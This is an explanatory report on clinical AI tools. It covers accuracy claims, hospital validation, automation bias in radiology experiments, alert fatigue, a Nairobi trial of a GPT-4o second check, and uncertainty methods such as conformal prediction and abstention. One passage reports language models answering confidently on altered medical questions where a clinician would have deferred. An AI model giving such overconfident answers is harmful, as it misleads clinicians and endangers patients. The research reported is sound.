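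The settlement involved no fine. For five years, Pieces must either explain what any measure it advertises means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor check the claim. It must also tell customers about known limits and harmful uses. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The California letter cites the case as an example of a developer making false claims, but the settlement did not establish that the claims were false.

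The claim was hard to support whatever the true rate was. Reviewers who find no severe errors need to check about 300,000 summaries before they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, and more if they find even one. The rate also depends on what counts as "severe" and on whether errors are counted per summary or per statement. The same choices changed the sepsis figures, and the settlement's disclosure terms address them.

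A later case outside medicine concerned the type of text used to test a tool, which corresponds to the patient population in a screening study. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission put the detector's accuracy on general text at 53% and alleged that the company had built the model only for academic writing.

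### Why developers keep the details private

Developers argue that disclosing all of a model's inputs and training data would help competitors copy it. The data often belong to hospitals that shared them under privacy agreements. Some developers also worry that a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer will quote the worst result out of context. These are fair reasons to keep the model secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold its positive predictive value at the recommended threshold, the number of patients tested and the share who had the condition, since none of these would help anyone copy the model.

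Small companies have a more serious argument about the burden of regulation. At the FDA's meeting, Kintsugi's founder and the head of another small company complained about long reviews and uncertain requirements. Speakers from patient and consumer groups replied that the 510(k) route was already too weak for mental health tools, and that a company could use its FDA authorisation to protect itself when patients were harmed.

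### How many hospitals run their own tests

With fewer disclosure duties on developers, hospitals must do more of the checking themselves. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals and found that 65% used AI or other predictive models. Of those that did, 79% got models from the company that supplied their record system, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals were therefore using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally.

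Hospitals with higher profit margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to run local tests, which leaves poorer hospitals most dependent on the vendor's figure. The survey recorded only whether a hospital had tested its models, so a check on 50 charts could count the same as a silent trial on 200,000 visits. A federal report on the 2024 round of the survey gave a higher figure, with about four in five hospitals using the models saying they had checked accuracy, but this figure is also self-reported.

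Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the healthcare sector had asked the federal health department for help evaluating AI tools, four months before HTI-5 removed the label. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably get those terms from a vendor, but a small rural hospital that takes whatever model comes with its record system has much less bargaining power.

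## What clinicians are shown and how it changes their decisions

A hospital may have an AI tool's FDA summary, the vendor's figures and its own test results on file, but the doctors and nurses who use the tool rarely see any of them. The tool shows them a flag, a colour, a number, a marked-up image or some text. Each of these formats leaves out part of what the model computed, and experiments have found that the format can change a clinician's diagnosis.

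### What each display leaves out

A yes/no alert hides how far the patient's score is from the threshold. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with software that estimated the likelihood of 33 findings and flagged those above 0.6. The flags alone would not distinguish 0.61 from 0.99, or 0.59 from 0.01, but the researchers also showed the estimates. The 0.6 threshold came from earlier work in which the software helped radiologists label images for training AI. A reader who saw only flags couldn't know where the threshold came from, and might take a missing flag to mean that the software had found nothing.

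Colour bands add one or two levels between yes and no. AI Consult, a tool in clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, uses the language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and shows green for no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose whom Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, was about to treat for a cold. A yellow box appeared, with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The model could raise the alert only because somebody had recorded the heart rate. Green means that the model found no problem in the notes, but a busy clinician could easily take it to mean that the patient is healthy.

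Some risk scores, such as Epic's sepsis score, rank patients without giving their probability of having the condition, but a scale of 0 to 100 makes them look like percentages. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at Emory was more than twice the one at Michigan, so a nurse who moved between the two hospitals would have to relearn what a score of 20 meant.

A tool that shows an actual percentage loses less information, because a clinician can weigh a 15% risk against the harm of acting on it. But the clinician may wrongly assume that the tool is calibrated for the hospital's own patients, or mistake the tool's confidence in its answer for the patient's risk.

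A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. It doesn't show how the model interpreted those parts or whether its conclusion is right. A bright patch over a lung can persuade a doctor that there is something wrong with the lung. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the scans again.

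The newest format is a written answer from generative AI. Topol's *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation* cites a March 2026 American Medical Association survey of 1,700 doctors, in which 72% used generative AI for at least one task and 35% used it in decisions about patient care. A written answer usually gives a diagnosis without a probability or any indication of how close the model came to giving a different one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than is justified, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

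The way a model explains its answer affects how accurately radiologists diagnose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with answers in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Across 2,020 assessments, the step-by-step format raised accuracy by 12.2% over working without AI and by 7.2% over the bare diagnosis. It also beat the comparison of possible diagnoses, even though the comparison seems more candid. These averages don't settle whether detailed reasoning also makes a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

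### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means disregarding it when it is right. Researchers usually measure over-reliance by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

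Between April and September 2022, 220 US physicians took part in a similar experiment on chest X-rays. Of these, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant called ChestAId, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians saw the advice with a box drawn around the suspicious area, and others saw it beside a typical example of the disease.

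| Readers | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Chest X-rays, advice with a box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Chest X-rays, advice with a typical example | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was, which in a clinic would lead to unnecessary tests.

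These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than no advice. Each gap therefore combines what clinicians gained from good suggestions with what they lost from bad ones. The mammograms with wrong ratings may also have been harder to read, although that can't explain the chest X-ray results, because wrong advice was assigned to X-rays at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the mammography readers used a simulated product, so the figures don't carry over directly to a deployed tool. The simulated product was right ten times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time, which would be unusual in a deployed tool.

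*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared how nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans completely unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false marks. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

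With three readers in each group, this is weak evidence that experience fully protects readers, and the mammography results suggest that it doesn't. The type of advice may also explain the difference, because an expert can see that a marked artery is normal, while a suggested category gives the reader nothing specific to check.

Some studies attribute errors to AI without testing how clinicians read without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts an answer as automation bias (over-reliance) whenever it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. That count includes any mistakes trainees would have made without AI.

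Over-reliance can also leave accuracy unchanged. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees were asked why they had revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's assessment. Those who changed their rating gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had missed. Those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI over their own first judgement. A doctor who does this would record the same rating but might be less inclined to look again.

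ChestAId also displayed a confidence figure between 65% and 94% with each piece of advice. There was no evidence that the figure affected how useful physicians found the advice or how sure they were of their final diagnosis. But when the advice was right, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with a box than with a typical example only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did better with a box only if the confidence was low. Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether or not the advice was correct.

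The experimenters picked the confidence figures at random, so they were unrelated to whether the advice was right, and physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. The experiment therefore shows little about how clinicians would use confidence figures that reflected the advice's accuracy.

### Disregarding good advice

Clinicians look too trusting when experiments give them wrong suggestions, but experiments that also measure their response to good advice find that they can be too sceptical. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first published in 2023) reports an experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities on chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford. For some patients, the radiologists saw only the X-ray. For others, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history (the doctor's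 notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or both.

The reference label was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Against this label, the AI had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. A formula combining the AI's estimate with the participant's own would have reached an AUC of 0.88, so the participants could have benefited from the AI.

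When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy didn't improve. Clinical history, in contrast, cut their average error by 4.0%.

The AI's average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it put the probability of an abnormality near zero, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. It helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. A radiologist who used the AI's estimates correctly would, on average, do at least as well with them as without them in every kind of case.

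To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule to the radiologists' estimates:

log odds with AI = d × (log odds from own reading) + b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

A perfect reader would have b and d both equal to 1 and would use a likelihood ratio that reflects only what the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own, so b was smaller than d. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

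Together, these errors can make a radiologist rely too much on an AI in some cases and too little on the same AI in others. Suppose she orders follow-up tests when the risk is above 25% and gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight (b = 0.5, d = 1).

Her first patient has a faint shadow, and she puts the risk at 20%. The AI has detected the same shadow, and its output is three times as common in patients with the abnormality as in those without. Because she has already taken the shadow into account, the output should multiply her odds by only about 1.2, for a risk of 23%. Instead, she treats it as new evidence, though she gives it less than full weight, and multiplies her odds by the square root of 3 rather than by 3. This gives a risk of 30%, and she orders tests that the evidence doesn't justify.

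She sees little sign of disease in her second patient and puts the risk at 10%. The AI has detected something she missed, and its output should multiply her odds by 5, raising the risk to 36%. She multiplies them by only the square root of 5 and gets 20%, so she doesn't order tests that the patient needs.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, also found that participants gave the AI too little weight. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they believe it is more accurate. If clinicians do the same, an inflated accuracy figure would lead them to rely more on a poor tool, and an honest figure might lead some of them to use a good tool more.

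Experiments that use only wrong advice would miss under-reliance. A radiologist who moves halfway towards the AI's answer in every case seems to rely on it too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. The radiologists in the mammography experiment also saw a category they could accept unchanged, while those who worked with the Stanford X-rays saw a probability and had to form their own estimate from it. That difference probably explains some of the contrast between the experiments, though neither compared the two formats on the same cases.

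### The clinician as a safeguard

Developers often answer worries about a tool's errors by saying that a clinician makes the final decision. That works if the clinician can tell when the tool is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states could do this. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a normal model, and others from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too readily in people over 80.

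Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The normal model with heat maps raised their accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while the biased model without heat maps lowered it by 11.3 points. The heat maps should have exposed the bias because they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But when clinicians saw heat maps with the biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the small improvement over the biased model alone could easily be chance.

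This was a survey with written cases, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patient or order another test. On a ward they might have caught more of the errors, but they would also have been more rushed.

Wrong percentages are harder to notice than an odd heat map, because one patient's outcome can't show that a stated risk is too high. If the model built at 50% prevalence stated a 70% risk where the true figure was 11%, a clinician who gave that evidence half weight would still arrive at about 60%. General scepticism does help when an overfitted model's risks are all too extreme, since moving every risk closer to even odds corrects that fault. The same adjustment would distort the risks from a well-calibrated model, and clinicians can't tell which kind they have without counting outcomes.

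Clinicians are better at catching false flags they can check on the spot than at catching cases the AI missed, because nothing prompts them to look again at a missed case. In MASAI and PRAIM, the large mammography studies in Sweden and Germany, radiologists using AI found more cancers without recalling more healthy women.

Records from a working hospital system show that radiologists differ widely in how often they reject an AI's positive results. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as the system introduced an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the positive results, and others accepted nearly all of them. Unless those who rejected more happened to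 see far more of the AI's mistakes, some of them were rejecting real clots or their colleagues were accepting false ones.

The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. The AI may have improved, or the radiologists may have learned that it was usually right or stopped checking as carefully. The rejection rate alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

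Follow-up scans give a partial check on cases where a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI hadn't found. In 54% of these later scans, taken within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, but treatment can also dissolve a clot, and patients who get a second scan aren't typical.

In *Who Goes First?*, radiologists who had to record their own reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Working in this order can therefore reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead clinicians to reject correct readings.

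Other remedies look less promising. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. The radiologists who read the Stanford X-rays did see probabilities, but didn't benefit on average. Agarwal and colleagues also offered some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy, which made no significant difference. A bonus isn't the same as responsibility for a patient, but this result suggests that the errors don't come from lack of effort.

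Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital would do better to divide cases between the AI and the radiologist, with one or the other deciding alone for most patients. Radiologists would rarely decide after seeing the AI's estimate. That estimate would determine who gets each case. The calculation relied on an AI tested on patients from one hospital system. If a new scanner shifted the AI's scores, it would also change which patients the AI handled alone, and no radiologist would look at those patients' scans.

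Hospitals could compensate for what clinicians miss by monitoring AI tools over time, but few do it thoroughly. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025), in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States. The most common method was to compare old AI results with the radiologists' reports by hand. The radiologists lacked time for this, and colleagues often didn't record the AI's errors because doing so added to their work. The paper cites a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents made no such comparison.

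The method is also flawed because it uses the radiologist's report as the reference label. When a radiologist accepts an AI error, the comparison counts the AI as correct. In the embolism records, the fall in rejections from 30% to 12% would look like an improvement in the AI's accuracy even if the radiologists had just become less careful. Sepsis alerts have the same problem when they prompt the orders used to confirm them.

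### False alerts and the response to true ones

In the Tufts analysis that counted every score, Epic's sepsis model raised 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who has checked a few dozen alerts learns that the next is almost certainly false. Ignoring any single alert is then reasonable, but true alerts look the same as false ones, so alert fatigue, as staff call it, can lead the nurse to ignore true ones too.

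The clearest measurement comes from bedside monitors, which are much older than AI tools. A 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used video to time 36 nurses' responses to alarms at an American children's hospital. In intensive care, 87% of clinical alarms needed no action, as did 99% on an ordinary ward. Nurses took longer to respond to a patient's alarm when that patient's monitor had produced more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. Some of the delay may have been sensible, since the nurse had often just seen the patient, but it is dangerous if the patient has since got worse.

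The number of alerts matters as well as their accuracy. In a 2017 study by Jessica Ancker and colleagues, 112 primary care clinicians received automatic reminders in their record software. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. At that rate, they would be about a third as likely to accept a reminder in a visit with four as in a visit with one. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose.

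A high dismissal rate doesn't prove that clinicians have alert fatigue. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. If only 4% of alerts are correct, a clinician who dismisses 96% of them might be making no mistakes. The share of true alerts that get a response matters more, but hospitals rarely measure it because they would first have to find out which alerts were true.

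AI alerts that are right more often get more attention. Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts from TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis tool, and radiologists accepted 84% of the AI's positive embolism results. This comparison is only suggestive, because clinicians had helped to design TREWS and radiologists have to read the scan whatever the AI finds.

A tool helps fewer patients when clinicians don't respond to its alerts, and its accuracy figures don't reflect this. Epic's model flagged 62% of sepsis patients at Tufts, where it ran without showing staff its alerts. If staff had seen the alerts and responded to 60% of both the true and the false ones, only 37% of sepsis patients would have benefited from a response.

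### An AI second check in Nairobi clinics

Few experiments with language models follow patients after the diagnosis. Topol mentions a randomised trial at one eye centre in which ophthalmologists made the right diagnosis in 92.2% of cases with AI and 75.4% without, but this difference does not show whether patients saw better. A trial of AI Consult, the traffic-light tool in Nairobi, measured both how clinicians responded to alerts and what happened to patients.

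*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Clinical officers train for three years and often treat patients without a doctor to consult. The researchers assigned 52 to use the record software with AI Consult and 51 to use it without. They enrolled 9,691 patients and phoned them three and 14 days after the visit.

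Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

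This is under-reliance in real care, and false alarms can't explain much of it, since so few alerts were wrong. But a correct alert isn't always worth acting on. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong. The reviewers also worked from written records, so they may have missed an officer's good reason for not acting on an alert, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test.

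The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital, a missed diagnosis and death. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a range from 45% lower to 8% higher.

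Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, but doesn't mention that the raw rate was slightly higher with AI. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the split of patients between the two groups differed by clinic. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If the clinics with many AI patients also had sicker patients, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but a result that changes direction with adjustment is poor evidence of a benefit.

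The evidence of better care is stronger in the officers' notes than in the treatment patients received. Reviewers of 2,000 sets of notes were more likely to approve the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may come from text the model wrote. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for feverish patients, in new diagnoses of high blood pressure or in the care of malnourished children, though some of these groups were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents a patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

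Several features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could talk to each other, and Penda already audited their work, which left less to improve. The model, GPT-4o, was also well behind the best available by the time the results appeared in 2026. Financial ties could have biased the trial in the tool's favor. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help, though OpenAI had no part in running the trial.

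Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results make an effect that large unlikely. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range of 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team considered extending the trial but decided it would cost too much.

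## How a deployed tool could state its uncertainty honestly

A clinician who sees a flag, a colour or a percentage needs to know how much to rely on it for that patient. Three things can make the output unreliable, and a method that measures one of them can miss the other two.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a sepsis tool estimates a patient's risk at 20%. Even if that estimate is exactly right, nobody knows whether this patient will be among the 20 in every 100 such patients who develop sepsis. This is outcome uncertainty, and only more information about the patient, such as another blood test, can reduce it. The tool can express this uncertainty fully by showing a well-calibrated percentage instead of only a flag.

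The 20% may also be wrong because the developers trained the model on a limited number of patients. Another sample of the same size would have produced a slightly different model and a different risk for the same patient. This is estimate uncertainty, and more training data reduces it.

The patient may also differ from the people on whom the developers built and tested the tool, as the pregnant women did with Kintsugi's speech model. This creates transfer uncertainty, which more data from the original hospitals does little to reduce.

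Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, show how uncertain a risk estimate can be. They built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them. To see how much chance had shaped each model, they used bootstrapping, which means drawing a new sample from the same patients, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, then rebuilding the model and noting the risk it gives. After 10,000 rounds, the small model's estimate for one person was 24%, with a range of about 8% to 58%. A doctor who saw only "24%" would not know that the true risk could be low or very high.

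In *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty in individual risk*, Thomassen and colleagues propose an easier way to express such a range, which is to state the number of similar patients whose outcomes would give an equally precise estimate. By a rough calculation, a range of 8% to 58% is about as precise as an estimate based on 11 similar patients.

Bootstrapping can't measure transfer uncertainty because it only resamples the original patients, so researchers need data from new patients. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer recurrence model that was tested on outside patients. Among those with a stated risk of 20%, the plausible range for the true risk was about 25% to 45%, entirely above the model's estimate.

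| Method | Outcome uncertainty | Estimate uncertainty | Transfer uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated percentage | Yes | No | No |
| Range from bootstrapping | No | Yes | No |
| Calibration curve from local patients, with its margin of error | No | Only for groups with the same stated risk | Yes, for the hospital as a whole |
| Conformal prediction | Yes, as a list of possible answers | Partly, by correcting overconfident scores | No |
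| Check for unusual inputs | No | No | Yes, for the individual patient |
| Abstention | Depends on what triggers it | Depends on what triggers it | Depends on what triggers it |

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, such as several possible diagnoses for a skin lesion. The set contains the right answer for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. The method works with any model, but it needs held-out cases, meaning patients with known diagnoses whose data the developers did not use to build the model.

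1. Score each held-out case by how badly the model did on it. A common score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. If it gave melanoma 80% and the patient did have melanoma, the score is 0.2.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th one as the cut-off. Here α is the share of errors the hospital accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.70.
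3. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible diagnosis would have if it were correct, and return every diagnosis that scores no more than the cut-off. At 0.70, that means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30%. A patient whose probabilities are 55% for a harmless mole, 35% for melanoma and 10% for a wart gets the set "harmless mole or melanoma".

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the proof. If the new patient comes from the same population as the held-out cases, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the 99 sorted scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at or below the 90th score, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. With only eight held-out cases, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't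 exist, so the tool has to return every diagnosis. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this version "split" conformal prediction and explains that people use it more often than the original because it needs much less computing.

The 90% is an average over many possible groups of held-out cases, but a hospital usually calibrates once and then uses the same cut-off for everyone. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this on images of colon tissue. With ten held-out images, 19% of the cut-offs gave coverage below 85%. This happens because the cut-off with ten cases is the worst of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% when all ten cases come from the easiest 85% of images. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 images, the shortfall disappeared.

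Even a correct set can be hard to use. A doctor can compare a calibrated 15% risk with the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way to act on a set. A set such as "harmless mole or melanoma" doesn't show which is more likely. A set with one diagnosis also looks like a 90% guarantee for that patient, but Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) explain in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* that the guarantee covers all patients together, not the subset who get a single answer.

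### The trap when a disease is rare

In screening, the right answer is nearly always "no disease". At 3.3% prevalence, a tool that gives everyone this answer is right 96.7% of the time, so it meets a 90% guarantee while missing every case.

Ordinary conformal prediction can come close to this result. A 90% target allows 1,000 errors in 10,000 people, three times the number who are ill, so the tool can be wrong about most of the sick and still meet the guarantee. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) measured the effect in 315 combinations of dataset and model, using 15 datasets from several fields. With a 90% target, the prediction sets included the right answer for only 30.5% of rare-class cases on average. Mehrtens and colleagues found the same pattern in skin images, where coverage met the target overall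 but was too high for ordinary moles and too low for melanoma.

The remedy is to calculate one cut-off from the sick patients alone and another from the healthy ones. In the benchmark, this raised average coverage of the rare class to 92.2%.

Separate guarantees require more data. If a dependable cut-off requires 200 held-out cases, the hospital needs 200 patients with the disease. As with recalibration, collecting these cases is quick for sepsis but slow for breast cancer.

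A 90% guarantee also offers less when the only answers are "disease" and "no disease". For sick patients, it means that at most 10% get "no disease" as their only answer. If staff treat "could be either" as a flag, this is the same as a sensitivity of at least 90%. Epic's model caught 62% of cases at Tufts, so reaching 90% would require a much lower threshold and many more flags. The guarantee also doesn't give the positive predictive value (PPV). Mehrtens and colleagues show that very different tools could meet a 90% target when there are only two answers. One tool could give 80% of patients one correct answer, 10% one wrong answer and 10% both answers. Another could give 90% of patients both answers and the other 10% a wrong one, which would be useless.

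### Why the guarantee fails when patients change

The proof assumes that a new patient's score is equally likely to fall anywhere among the held-out scores. If a new scanner makes images harder for the model, new patients' scores will tend to be higher, and more than 10% will exceed the cut-off.

Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with tissue slides from five clinics. They trained a tumour detector on slides from three, and the guarantee held for other slides from the same clinics. It failed at the other two until they calculated a new cut-off from 1,000 images collected there. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of slides with a tumour. With separate cut-offs for the sick and the healthy, the guarantee holds when prevalence changes, because sick patients are then compared only with other sick patients. It still fails with a new machine or a shift from advanced to early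 disease.

Recalibration can also stop working when recordings become noisier. Bench (2026), in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, recalibrated a detector of atrial fibrillation that uses the optical pulse sensors found in wearable devices. This cut the expected calibration error from 0.087 to 0.059, but the stated confidence became unreliable again when Bench added random noise to the recordings. False positives rose from 409 to 3,746 among 9,580 recordings without the condition. The noise was artificial and heavy, but a loose strap could cause a similar problem.

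A tool can't detect such a change from its own confidence, which may stay high. It needs a separate check on whether the input looks like the data the tool was tested on, such as the classifier Wiley and colleagues used to distinguish the pregnant women's recordings from the older interviews. A flag shows only that the patient is unusual, and the tool may still be right.

### Abstention and the hardest cases

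A radiologist interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A tool could instead abstain, which means giving no answer for a patient and passing the case to a person.

Language models may rarely abstain even when given the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), reviewers judged that a clinician would have deferred or asked for more information on 38 of 49 altered medical questions. The models abstained on only five of those 38.

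The results are better for mammography, where researchers can choose the rule for abstaining. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study, led by Sarah Verboom, of 41,469 screening exams from Utrecht. For each exam, the AI estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. The researchers used half of the exams to set the thresholds and the other half to test them. If the AI was certain, its decision stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual.

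| | Two radiologists for every exam | AI decides when certain |
|---|---|---|
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the exams it was certain about and 0.87 on the rest, so its uncertainty measure separated easy cases from hard ones. But the researchers calculated these results from old exams and the decisions radiologists had made at the time, and they assumed that radiologists given only the uncertain exams would read them as well as before. The 38% saving is measured in exams rather than hours, and the uncertain exams, which more often came from younger women with dense breasts, may take longer to read.

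Critics object that abstention leaves clinicians alone with the cases where they most need help, so the tool saves time but adds little skill. There is also evidence that abstaining itself affects clinicians' decisions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases of patients with sudden breathing failure. An AI estimated the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease separately, and the clinicians chose treatments. One group saw every estimate. The other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong estimates and a few of the right ones, and still saw the rest. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's estimate was wrong or would have been withheld.

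| | No AI | Wrong estimates shown | Wrong estimates withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong estimates removed the extra overtreatment but not the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have read "defers" as a sign that the condition was unlikely, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral meant no opinion. Or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Compared with working without AI, clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool left out 13 percentage points more of the needed treatments, while those who had used one left out two points more. The study was too small to test that difference.

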